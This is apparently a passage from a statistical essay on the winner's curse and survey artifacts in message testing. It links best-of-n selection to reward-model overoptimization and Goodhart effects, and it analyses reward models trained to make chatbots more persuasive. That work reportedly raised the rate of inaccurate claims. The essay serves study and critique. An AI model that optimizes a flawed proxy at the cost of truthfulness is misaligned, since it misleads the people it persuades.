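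Coppock, Hill and Vavreck had earlier tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). The average ad moved vote choice by 0.7 pp, close to the later presidential figure, but the estimated spread was 2 pp, about six times the later spread. On a five-point favourability scale the spread was 0.07 points, equivalent to 1.75 points on a 0–100 scale.

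The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Coppock and colleagues divided 1,000 or 2,000 people a week among three or four groups, so each estimate was noisy, and the differences between ads were not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$ for vote choice and 0.09 for favourability). Their best guess is a spread of 2 pp, but the data are also consistent with a much smaller one. The larger archive is better evidence, and it suggests a spread between 0.3 and 1.4 pp for professionally made ads in American elections, where most voters have already made up their minds. Messages about less familiar policies could differ more.

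### Shrinking the scores

The simplest correction for the winner's curse is *shrinkage*, which moves every score part of the way towards the average:

$$\text{corrected score}_i = \text{average} + R \times (\text{score}_i - \text{average})$$

Here $R$ is the reliability. In the running example, the variance of the scores is 4.375. The disagreement among people who saw the same message implies a noise variance of 3.125, which leaves 1.25 for real differences in average answers. So $R = 1.25/4.375 \approx 0.29$, and the winner's lead shrinks from 5.2 pp to 1.5 pp. On average, this removes the 3.7 points that were noise.

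The formula doesn't need to include $n$, the number of messages, even though the winner's curse gets worse as $n$ grows. The top score's lead grows too, so shrinking it by the same fraction makes a larger correction. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a general version of this for experiments selected by their results. If the assumed distribution of true effects is right, the shrunken estimates need no further adjustment for selection.

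The tester has to estimate $R$, and even a large archive may not determine it precisely. For the 2020 presidential ads, the interval for the spread runs from 0.14 to 0.50 pp. By the same rough calculation as before, $R$ could be from 0.02 to 0.22. For a winner that looked 2 pp better than average, the corrected lead would be between 0.04 and 0.45 pp.

Shrinkage also goes wrong if a few messages really are exceptional. Using a single $R$ discounts a brilliant leaflet's high score as mostly luck, because for most leaflets with such a score it would be. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a hybrid method that shrinks extreme scores by a smaller fraction. They tried it on 167 online experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the second result with about 12% less error than the uncorrected score, and the hybrid method with about 21% less. In an earlier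 version of the paper (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), the uncorrected 90% intervals performed about as well as the corrected ones across these experiments, so the gain was in the estimates themselves.

The hybrid method corrects too little when effects do follow a bell curve. In the running example, it would cut the winner's lead only to about 3.7 pp, when the correct figure is 1.5 pp. Which method is better depends on how often messages have extreme effects. Researchers could use the scores to help estimate this, but they can't tell from the scores whether a message is extremely persuasive or has an extreme artifact.

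### Correcting the winner alone

Some methods need no assumption about how effects vary across messages and instead use the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed the best-known of these in *Inference on Winners* and applied it to the choice between job-training programmes.

Suppose the winning leaflet scores 8 pp, the runner-up scores 5 pp, and each score has a standard error of 1.77 pp. The winner had to score above 5 to be selected, so the correction uses only scores above 5. The corrected estimate is the true effect for which half of those scores would be above 8 and half below. Here it is 7.9 pp, only 0.1 pp less than the measured score. If the runner-up had scored 7.5 pp, the same calculation would give 4.1 pp. The winner would then have needed a score above 7.5 to be selected, so a score of 8 would be weak evidence of a large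 effect.

The resulting estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, whichever leaflet wins. But when the top messages score about the same, the margin of error can become very large. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid version, which limits the margin by combining the first method with a more conservative interval that allows for any of the messages winning.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes another solution, the *zoom correction*. A tester could calculate margins of error wide enough that all 100 are probably right at once, and then use the winner's. With 100 messages and a noise of 1.77 pp, that margin would be about ±6.1 points, compared with ±3.5 for a message chosen in advance. But if most of the 100 messages had no realistic chance of winning, this margin is wider than necessary.

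The zoom correction concentrates on the messages near the top. For each possible set of true effects, it tests whether the observed scores are plausible, allowing wide deviations for messages far behind the leader and tighter ones for those close to it. The interval for the winner contains every true effect that passes. If all 100 messages are tied, the margin is about 6.1 points, and as the winner's lead grows, the margin falls towards 3.5. The method also works when the scores are correlated, such as when all the messages share a control group.

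### When a correction changes the decision

If every message has the same number of respondents, shrinkage cannot change which message ranks first, because it pulls every score toward the average by the same fraction. A campaign that only needs to choose which leaflet to print can therefore ignore the winner's curse.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make this point by separating three quantities. One is how far the winning score exceeds the winner's own true effect. Another is how far it exceeds the true effect of the best message in the test, which may be a different one. The third is *regret*, the loss from choosing the winner and not the best message. They satisfy a simple identity:

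$$\text{excess over the winner} - \text{excess over the best} = \text{regret}$$

These methods count the artifact as part of the true effect. On that definition, the winner in the running example scores 5.2 pp above average, but its true lead is 1.5 pp and the best message's is about 2.8 pp. The winner's score therefore overstates its own true lead by 3.7 points and the best message's by 2.4. The regret, which is the gap between the two true leads, is 1.3 points. Correcting the estimate reduces the 3.7-point error but not the regret.

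One correction, splitting the sample, even increases regret. The tester chooses the winner using half of the respondents and estimates its effect using the other half, so the luck that helped it win doesn't affect the estimate. But the choice then depends on only 100 people per message, and the winner's expected genuine advantage falls from 1.2 pp to 0.9 pp. Berman and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, some based on data from Optimizely, a company that runs website experiments. The uncorrected scores were the best guide to which option to choose. The best method for estimating the winner's effect depended on how close the options were, and correcting wasn't worthwhile when one was far ahead.

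A correction matters more when the campaign has to compare the winner with something outside the test. Suppose years of use have shown that an existing leaflet is 3 pp better than the average new one. The new winner, at 5.2 pp above average, seems clearly better, but shrinkage reduces that estimate to 1.5 pp, so the campaign should keep the old leaflet. The correction also matters more for deciding whether a message is worth its printing costs, or for telling a client what to expect.

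### Why these corrections leave the artifact in

All of these methods treat each score as a true effect plus noise of roughly known size, but this "true effect" includes the artifact. For example, Zrnic and Fithian define their target as the mean of the winner's estimate, which is the overall average plus $T_i + A_i$.

The methods estimate noise from how much answers vary among people who saw the same message. If a leaflet's closing plea adds 3 points to everybody's answer, the answers vary just as much as before, so the estimated noise doesn't change. With more respondents, the noise shrinks towards zero, and so do the corrections. In an unlimited sample, none of the methods would reduce the winner's 2.8 pp lead, even though 0.6 pp of it is artifact.

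With 200 respondents per message, shrinkage cuts the winner's lead from 5.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but the 0.3 points of artifact remain, so their share of the lead rises from about 6% to 20%. The corrected lead is much closer to the truth but still somewhat overstates the winner's advantage in persuasion.

No formula can separate genuine persuasion from the artifact using the scores alone. Suppose a second set of 100 messages has the two spreads swapped, so that genuine persuasion varies by 0.5 pp and the artifact by 1 pp. The scores in both sets follow the same bell curve, with a variance of 4.375. In both, the winner scores about 5.2 pp above average, and shrinkage reduces this to 1.5. But genuine persuasion accounts for 1.2 of those 1.5 points in the first set and only 0.3 in the second. To tell the sets apart, a tester needs outside information about the size of the artifact, or a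 second measurement that the artifact affects differently.

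## When artifacts outweigh genuine persuasion among the top-scoring messages

If a tester surveys so many people that no sampling noise remains, the winning message's lead consists only of genuine persuasion and survey artifact. In the simplest model, the artifact's share of that lead does not grow as the tester tries more messages. Whether it grows in practice depends on properties of artifacts that nobody has measured.

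### The share that never changes

Assume, as before, that $T_i$ and $A_i$ follow independent bell curves. Setting the noise to zero in the earlier formulas for the winner gives

$$E[T_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_A^2}}, \qquad E[A_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_A^2}}$$

Both grow with $z_n$, so $z_n$ cancels when we divide the artifact by the whole lead:

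$$\text{artifact's share of the lead} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_A^2}$$

In the running example, where the spread is 1 pp for persuasion and 0.5 pp for artifacts, artifacts make up 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the winner's extra measured persuasion, however many messages the tester tries. The top-scoring message of 100 has about 2.2 pp of extra persuasion and 0.56 pp of extra artifact, and the top-scoring message of 10,000 has about 3.4 pp and 0.86 pp. A bigger search therefore overstates the winner's persuasion by more points, but it also finds a more persuasive message, so cost is the tester's only reason to stop early.

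Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same split for AI systems. They selected AI-written answers by one reward model's scores, then judged the selected answers with a larger reward model that stood in for human opinion. As they selected from more answers, the judged quality rose at first and then fell. Independent normal errors can't cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that their errors must have broken one of the assumptions.

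They also showed that the split holds approximately for errors with any distribution, as long as the errors are independent of true quality and stay within narrow limits. For example, if any two leaflets' artifacts differ by at most a fraction of a point, a tester doesn't need to know exactly how the artifacts are distributed.

### When the messages persuade about equally well

The artifact makes up more than half of the lead when its spread exceeds that of genuine persuasion. If the artifact's spread were 2 pp and persuasion's still 1 pp, the artifact's share would be 80%. Searching would still help a little, since the best of 100 messages would have 1.1 pp of extra persuasion and 4.5 pp of extra artifact.

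Even a small artifact can outweigh genuine persuasion, because the messages may differ very little in how well they persuade. In the archive of campaign ads, $T_i + A_i$ had a spread of 1.4 pp for the 2018 ads, so an artifact with a spread of about 1 pp would account for half of the variance. For the 2020 presidential ads, where the combined spread was 0.3 pp, 0.21 pp would be enough. That is much smaller than the effect of a mild hint in the demand experiments, which moved answers by about 1.6 points.

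Still, a hint that every ad contains doesn't make their measured effects differ, and professional ads for the same candidate mostly make their purpose equally plain. The presidential figures show only that the ads differ little in how persuasive they really are, so an artifact would have little real variation to outweigh.

### One plea in a hundred

So far every message has had a small artifact. Suppose instead that one leaflet in every 100 ends with a plea that adds 4 pp to its score, and the other 99 have no artifact. Genuine persuasion still follows a bell curve with a spread of 1 pp and is unrelated to the plea. The 4 pp figure is invented, but it lies within the range of 0 to 6 pp that the demand experiments suggested for rewording one sentence.

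The average artifact is only 0.04 pp, and its spread is $4\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.4$ pp, less than in the running example. By the formula for bell curves, the artifact should make up about 14% of the winner's lead.

But most of that spread comes from a few messages, and those are the ones that win. A pool of $n$ leaflets contains at least one plea with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. That is 10% for 10 leaflets, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. To calculate the winner's expected persuasion, let

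$$F(x) = 0.99\,\Phi(x) + 0.01\,\Phi(x-4)$$

be the chance that a random leaflet scores below $x$. The winner either has no plea and a score of $x$ that is all genuine, or has a plea and genuine persuasion of $x - 4$. Adding up both possibilities gives

$$E[T_{\text{winner}}] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[\,0.99\,x\,\varphi(x) + 0.01\,(x-4)\,\varphi(x-4)\,\big]\,F(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

| Leaflets tested | Chance of a plea in the pool | Winner's genuine persuasion (pp) | Winner's artifact (pp) | Genuine persuasion if no leaflet had a plea (pp) |
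|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.40 | 0.4 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | 2.4 | 2.51 |
| 250 | 92% | 0.99 | 3.5 | 2.82 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.15 | 3.9 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.85 |

In the table, the winner's measured score keeps rising as the pool grows, but its genuine persuasion peaks at around 25 leaflets and then falls by more than a third. With 100 leaflets, a leaflet with a plea wins about 95% of the time if the pool contains one, and on average the artifact makes up about two thirds of the winner's score. A leaflet that scores 4 pp above average has a 97% chance of containing a plea, because a leaflet with a plea needs only ordinary persuasion to score that high, while one without a plea would have to be four standard deviations above average.

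The results recover at the bottom because ten thousand leaflets include about a hundred with pleas, and the tester ends up choosing the most persuasive of those. That leaflet is as persuasive as the best of 100 clean ones, so testing the other 9,900 added nothing. To beat the result from 25 leaflets, the tester would have to try more than a thousand.

If the artifact were smaller, with the plea adding 2 pp instead of 4, genuine persuasion would never fall. It would reach about 2.2 pp with 100 leaflets and 2.4 pp with 1,000, compared with 2.5 and 3.2 pp without pleas. This is because a good argument often raises a leaflet's score by more than 2 pp, but almost never by more than 4.

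A small pilot would give little warning. With 10 leaflets, the pleas cost the tester only 0.14 pp of persuasion on average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this for AI answers that a reward model scores. If a fraction $p$ of candidates has faulty scores of any kind, then the expected quality of the best of $n$ changes by at most

$$(\text{best possible quality} - \text{worst possible}) \times \big(1 - (1-p)^n\big)$$

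This limit is close to zero while $n$ is much smaller than $1/p$, but it gives the tester no useful guarantee once $n$ is much larger. Gui and colleagues also show that no test of a limited number of candidates can rule out a decline with more, so a campaign that gets good results from the best of 20 messages has learned little about how the best of 2,000 would perform.

Someone testing 100 leaflets can read the top few and throw out any that beg. This works less well for artifacts nobody knows to look for, and it becomes harder when a program writes and selects thousands of messages without anyone reading them.

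### How fast large artifacts become rare

The plea's effect was fixed at 4 pp, so the artifact could grow no larger. If larger artifacts exist, the result depends on how quickly they become rare as their size increases, which statisticians describe as the *tail* of the distribution. In a bell curve with a spread of 0.5 pp, an artifact near 1 pp is about 400 times as common as one near 2 pp, which is about 22,000 times as common as one near 3 pp, so each extra point reduces the frequency by a larger factor. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, this factor shrinks instead. If the frequency falls with the fourth power of size, an artifact of 1 pp is 16 times as common as one of 2 pp, but one of 10 pp is only about 1.5 times as common as one of 11 pp.

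Suppose a leaflet scores 15 percentage points above average. If persuasion follows a bell curve and artifacts have a heavy tail, the most likely explanation is an ordinary leaflet with a huge artifact. A slightly more persuasive leaflet would still need an artifact almost as large to get the same score, so the score is almost no evidence of how persuasive the leaflet is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into two theorems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Write $V$ for a candidate's true value and $X$ for the error in its score, assume the two are independent, and look only at candidates whose total score is at least $t$. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then

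$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

so the very highest scorers are no better than the average candidate. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential decline, as a bell curve's is, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the top scorers instead rises forever. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the tail of the error decides the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

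Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with pools of 1 to 65,536 candidates, repeating each simulation 100 times. They gave the true value a spread of 2 and most of the errors a spread of 1, the same two-to-one ratio as in the running example. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the pool grew. With heavier-tailed errors (two Student t distributions and a lognormal), it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried. The decline began at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of these, and only near the largest pool sizes in the sixth. With Lévy errors, which have infinite variance, selection never improved the winner's true value.

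The simulation is useful because the theorems concern infinitely high scores, which a 0–100 opinion scale doesn't allow. An artifact on such a scale can't strictly have a heavy tail, but its distribution can look heavy-tailed over the range that a search of a few hundred messages reaches, and the simulated declines began there. The plea example shows the same pattern with an artifact that never exceeds 4 pp.

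A newer result limits how badly a moderately heavy tail can inflate scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider scores whose tails satisfy

$$P(|X| \ge t) \le 2\,e^{-(t/K)^{\theta}}$$

where $K$ sets the scale. A value of $\theta = 2$ means a tail like the bell curve's, 1 means an exponential tail, and anything lower counts as heavy. They prove that the expected score of the best of $n$ grows no faster than roughly $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates doubles $\log n$, so this limit rises by a factor of about 1.4 for a bell-curve tail and 4 for $\theta = 1/2$. That is a lot of inflation, but it isn't an explosion. Best-of-n can only choose from messages that somebody actually produced, which makes it less fragile than some ways of training an AI system on the same scores.

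The bound applies to the measured score, not the true value. With $\theta = 1/2$ and normally distributed persuasion, Kwa and colleagues' first theorem still applies, so the winner's score would rise slowly while its genuine persuasion fell back to average. The bound does not apply to lognormal or Student t errors, because their tails are too heavy.

### A ceiling on real attitude change

Genuine persuasion may reach its limit before the artifact does. There are only so many good arguments for a wealth tax, and once a reader has seen them all, a better leaflet can't add much. Suppose genuine persuasion is spread evenly between 1.73 pp below average and 1.73 pp above it, which again gives a standard deviation of 1 pp, and the artifact follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp.

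| Messages tested | Genuine persuasion (pp) | Artifact (pp) | Artifact's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 1.63 | 51% |

The artifact's share now grows as the tester tries more messages, although the variances are the same as in the running example. Going from 100 to 10,000 messages adds 0.8 pp to the winner's measured persuasion, and almost nine tenths of that is artifact. But genuine persuasion doesn't fall, so the tester loses only the money spent on testing.

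Gui and colleagues prove how the winner's true quality changes as the number of messages grows, assuming that quality has a ceiling and the error is independent of it. With a normal error, the winner's quality approaches the ceiling, though very slowly. With a Laplace error, whose frequency falls by the same factor for every extra point, quality levels off below the ceiling, at 1.38 pp in this example. With a heavy-tailed error, quality eventually returns to the average.

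The effect of an artifact probably has a limit too, since people will do only so much for a stranger. If it reaches that limit before persuasion reaches its own, searching through more messages will mostly turn up better arguments, as in the last row of the plea example. Nobody knows which limit comes first for survey messages.

### When persuasion and artifact go together or apart

Space on a leaflet is limited, and a paragraph of flattery takes the place of a paragraph of evidence. That would make persuasion and artifact negatively correlated. If both still follow bell curves and their correlation is $\rho$, the winner's expected extra persuasion and extra artifact become

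$$E[T_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_T(\sigma_T + \rho\,\sigma_A)}{s}, \qquad E[A_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_A(\sigma_A + \rho\,\sigma_T)}{s}$$

where $s = \sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_A}$ is the spread of the scores.

A negative correlation between persuasion and artifact shifts selection toward whichever varies more, so it can be harmless. In the running example, a correlation of −0.5 makes the winner's extra artifact exactly zero, because selecting for persuasion also selects against large artifacts. But when the artifact has the larger spread and the correlation is below $-\sigma_T/\sigma_A$, the winner is on average less persuasive than a typical message. With an artifact spread of 2 pp and a correlation of −0.6, the best of 100 messages would persuade 0.3 pp less than the average message, while its artifact would be 4.4 pp larger. Testing 10,000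 messages would lower the winner's persuasion further.

A positive correlation is at least as plausible. For example, a friendly tone might make people both listen and want to please. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the artifact's share from 20% to 29%, but the winner's genuine persuasion would also rise slightly.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines a more extreme dependence, in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. Selecting harder for the sum of true value and error then drives the true value towards zero, the minimum in that model, while the error grows without limit.

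Dependence between a candidate's error and its true value can also undermine selection when the two are uncorrelated. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, candidates of middling value have large random errors that average zero, while very good and very bad candidates have none. The errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated with value, but the very highest scores all belong to middling candidates with large positive errors, so strong selection picks an average candidate.

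Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their spread depends on quality, the winner's quality approaches the level where errors vary most as the pool grows. That level may be below average. They simulated pools of up to 512 candidates in which the worst candidates had the most variable errors. In four of six versions, the winner's quality clearly declined once the pool passed some size, and in the worst version, the winner was worse than a candidate picked at random. One of those four versions had a rank accuracy of 83%, meaning roughly that the scores put 83% of pairs in the right order. Choosing the top-scoring message from hundreds can therefore yield a bad one even when the scores are good for comparing two ordinary messages.

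Something similar could happen with leaflets. Those with solid arguments may all have about the same artifact, while those without solid arguments use everything from guilt to jokes, which can affect people's answers in very different ways.

### Two kinds of leaflet

Mixed pools like this also allow a rough calculation of when the wrong kind of message dominates the top scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study AI answers to problems with a right answer. If a reward model scores correct answers higher on average but wrong answers more variably, picking the top-scoring answer works well in small pools and badly in large ones.

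To borrow the idea, take one group of leaflets with sober arguments, whose scores average 6 pp with a spread of 1, and another with emotional appeals, whose scores average 4 pp with a spread of 2. The highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve is very roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the top scores of the two groups are level when

$$6 + 1 \times \sqrt{2\ln n} = 4 + 2 \times \sqrt{2\ln n}$$

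Solving for $n$ gives the general formula:

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\text{difference in means})^2}{2\,(\text{difference in spreads})^2}\right)$$

Here the means differ by 2 and the spreads by 1, so $n^* = e^2 \approx 7$. If the emotional leaflets averaged 3 pp, the gap between the means would be 3 and $n^*$ would be $e^{4.5} \approx 90$. A gap of 4 would give about 3,000. The crossover rises quickly because $n^*$ grows exponentially with the square of the gap.

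Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as a leading-order approximation to the point where the wrong answers catch up, not as the exact best number to sample. It is quite rough for small pools, where $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ overstates the highest draw. With the exact values of $z_n$, the top scores in the two examples are equal at about 27 and 440 leaflets per group, four or five times as many as the formula gives. In their simulations, though, $n^*$ agreed well with the pool size at which accuracy peaked. A tester could treat $n^*$ as an early warning.

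The crossover can lead a tester to choose a less persuasive leaflet. Suppose the sober leaflets' scores are entirely genuine, and the emotional leaflets' genuine effects also have a spread of 1 pp, with an artifact that averages zero adding the rest of the variance in their scores. With 100 leaflets in each group, the top-scoring sober leaflet would score about 8.5 pp, all of it genuine. The top-scoring emotional leaflet would score about 9.0 pp, of which only 5.3 would be genuine. A tester who printed the emotional leaflet would lose about 3 pp of persuasion compared with the best sober one, and would have done better with an average sober leaflet.

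Leaflets are neither right nor wrong, and nobody has shown that they fall into two groups like this. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### Evidence from scores that someone could check

Researchers can test these ideas on math and programming problems, where they know which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with an AI model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so wrong answers can get the top scores in a large pool.

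Gui and colleagues looked directly at the top of the ranking. They sort candidates by score and plot the average true quality at each rank. If $Q(u)$ is the quality at score percentile $u$, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the expected quality of the best of $n$ is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, this average depends more on the right-hand end of the curve. With 64 candidates, the top 1% gets nearly half of the weight. Adding candidates can make the winner worse only if the curve turns down somewhere, so auditing the highest scorers can reveal a problem that the overall accuracy of the scores hides.

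They applied the audit to 13 reward models on each of five kinds of task, 65 combinations in all, with 32 answers per question. The top eighth of answers were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of those reward models chose correct answers most often when it had two candidates, and about 6 percentage points less often when it had 32. Three others lowered correctness from the second candidate on.

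The audit's results look more reassuring than Yano and colleagues', but the two are compatible. A wider spread among wrong answers guarantees a decline only with enough candidates, and 32 may be far too few. The audit suggests that small searches are usually safe with current reward models, but it provides little evidence about searches through thousands of candidates.

None of this evidence comes from persuasion surveys. Nobody seems to have checked whether survey artifacts follow a bell curve or are independent of genuine persuasion, so the constant 20% is as much an assumption as the declines are. The heavy tails in the theorems, the ceiling, and the two groups of leaflets are also assumptions. Zhang and colleagues' bound is an exception, since it depends only on the tail of the total score, which a tester with enough messages could estimate. An archive as big as the one with 617 campaign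 ads would contain about six messages with a one-in-a-hundred artifact. If each ad had about 500 viewers, a 4 pp artifact would be more than three times the noise in its score, so the six might well stand out.

Six ads with high scores caused by artifacts would stand out in the same way as six brilliant ads. Gui and colleagues had a similar problem predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help. The true quality of the highest scorers predicted this almost perfectly, but the spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing true quality, did no better than guessing.

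## Reward models and reinforcement learning on survey answers

A chatbot constantly writes new replies, so a developer choosing between them needs scores within seconds. A reward model trained on survey answers can supply those scores. If the answers contain an artifact that depends on a message's wording, a good reward model will predict the artifact too.

### Turning answers into a training signal

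*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations from the first of its three studies, in which UK participants rated a policy before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it. Hackenburg and colleagues cut every conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on). They trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In about half of the examples, the model also saw the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and some demographic details.

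The researchers gave the model side tasks to keep it from memorising quirks of the data. It had to predict whether the person gave the latest message a thumbs-up, what they would say next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. The researchers used only the prediction of persuasion to choose replies, but the side tasks still taught the model what makes a conversation pleasant, which might help it pick up a courtesy effect if the survey answers contained one.

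A developer can use the finished reward model to pick among drafted replies (*reranking*) or to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Hackenburg and colleagues used only reranking.

### What pooling removes and what it keeps

One person's change of answer is very weak evidence about the effect of one conversation. In the running example, individual answers vary by about 15 points even after accounting for the first answer, while messages differ by only about 1 pp. But training a reward model on thousands of conversations can pick up features that go with larger changes. Suppose that 1% of the 56,283 conversations contain a plea to reconsider. The average change in those 563 conversations has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{563} \approx 0.6$ pp, so a plea that adds 4 pp would be easy to detect.

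The predicted score of reply $i$ is therefore roughly

$$\text{predicted score}_i = \text{overall average} + \hat{T}_i + \hat{A}_i + M_i$$

where $\hat{T}_i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ are the parts of genuine persuasion and survey artifact that the text predicts. Most of the sampling noise is gone. So is any artifact unrelated to the text, such as some participants being keener to please than others. An artifact that comes from the wording remains.

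The last term, $M_i$, is the reward model's own error. Some of it is leftover sampling noise. If a phrase that has no effect happened to appear mostly in conversations with easily persuaded people, the model may score every later reply containing it too highly. Error can also arise because a chatbot replies more warmly to somebody who is already being persuaded, so warm replies may predict persuasion without causing it. The model can also go wrong on text unlike anything in its training data. New survey respondents don't share these errors, so surveying them about the chosen replies will expose $M_i$, though it won't expose $A_i$.

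Hackenburg and colleagues also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a chatbot to imitate examples. They used 9,270 conversations from the quarter in which people had moved furthest beyond what their initial opinions and backgrounds predicted. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Luck in who took part may be enough to explain the disappointing result, because the chatbots were mostly imitating conversations with people who would have moved a lot anyway. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 15 points across individuals, these people moved about 19 points more than expected. Only about 0.1 of those 19 points is due to the conversation if the effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 0.3 if it is 2 points.

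### What the reward model achieved

In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the reward model on two of Meta's openly available Llama models, one about 50 times as large as the other. Choosing from 12 drafts at each turn raised the average persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points (pp), from a baseline of 7.3 pp. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to about 9 pp, which they note made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

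The gains were smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Choosing from 12 replies made almost no difference in the second study (−0.08 pp), and choosing from 20 added 0.80 pp in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 pp, compared with a baseline of 9.8 pp. The researchers suggest that these models' replies varied less, which left the reward model less to choose from.

By a rough calculation, the predictable part of $T_i + A_i$ may have had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 pp between replies to the same message. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so if the gains add up across turns, the Llama models gained about 0.33 pp per turn. The best of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and dividing 0.33 pp by 1.63 gives about 0.2 pp. The same calculation gives about 0.06 pp for the commercial models in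 the third study.

The reward model always chose among replies written under the same instructions, such as "tell stories" or "focus on facts". Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written under different instructions would have worked better.

The reward model also reduced the accuracy of the Llama models' factual claims. The share that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.89. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was slightly less persuasive (−0.73 pp, which may be chance). They think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of packing in more claims.

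To estimate how persuasive a developer could make a chatbot by combining all these methods, the researchers trained a second kind of model, a random forest, to predict the average effect of each combination of chatbot, instructions, training and personalisation. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. The predictions were *out-of-fold*, meaning that the random forest that predicted each conversation's effect was trained without that conversation's result. A conversation therefore couldn't be selected because its own participant's opinion happened to change a lot. The 500 conversations had an average effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp overall, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

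This is a good way to avoid the winner's curse, and the extra 6.5 points are far too many to be luck. But the random forest predicted answers to the same survey that was then used to measure the result. If some instructions produce a larger artifact than others, the forest would have learned to choose those instructions, and the artifact would appear again in the 15.9 points.

### How much of the gain could be artifact

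Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots with and without the reward model and gave them all the same survey. The gain of 2.32 percentage points on the Llama models therefore can't come from an artifact that affected both groups equally or from the reward model's own errors, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dropout can't explain it either, because the share of people who left was less than one percentage point higher when the reward model chose the replies. The gain could still include an artifact that is larger for the replies the reward model preferred.

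With so little variation between replies, even a weak artifact could matter. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains a cue that raises measured persuasion by 1.6 points, about as much as the mild hints in the demand experiments. There would be an 11% chance that at least one of 12 drafts contained the cue, so always choosing a draft with the cue would add about 0.17 pp per turn, or half of the observed gain. This estimate is probably too high, because a fourth hint is unlikely to move anyone as far as the first. Nobody has shown that the replies contained such cues.

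Some of the results suggest that friendliness did not inflate the scores much. The researchers randomly gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. One set, based on a method called deep canvassing, told the chatbot to listen, reflect and make people feel understood before arguing. It did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive, even though it seems like a good way to produce polite agreement. Instructions to provide facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 pp compared with 8.3 pp for the instruction to be persuasive. But a chatbot that spends its turns listening makes fewer arguments, which could hide the effect of polite agreement on the scores.

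The survey questions offer some protection against acquiescence. The items included statements that the policy "would be a bad idea" and that it "would have good consequences", so someone who agrees with everything lowers their score on the first and raises it on the second.

Extra factual claims explain only a little of the reward model's success. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion, so the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 pp gain. The rest may come from better-chosen arguments, a clearer style, artifacts, or some combination of these.

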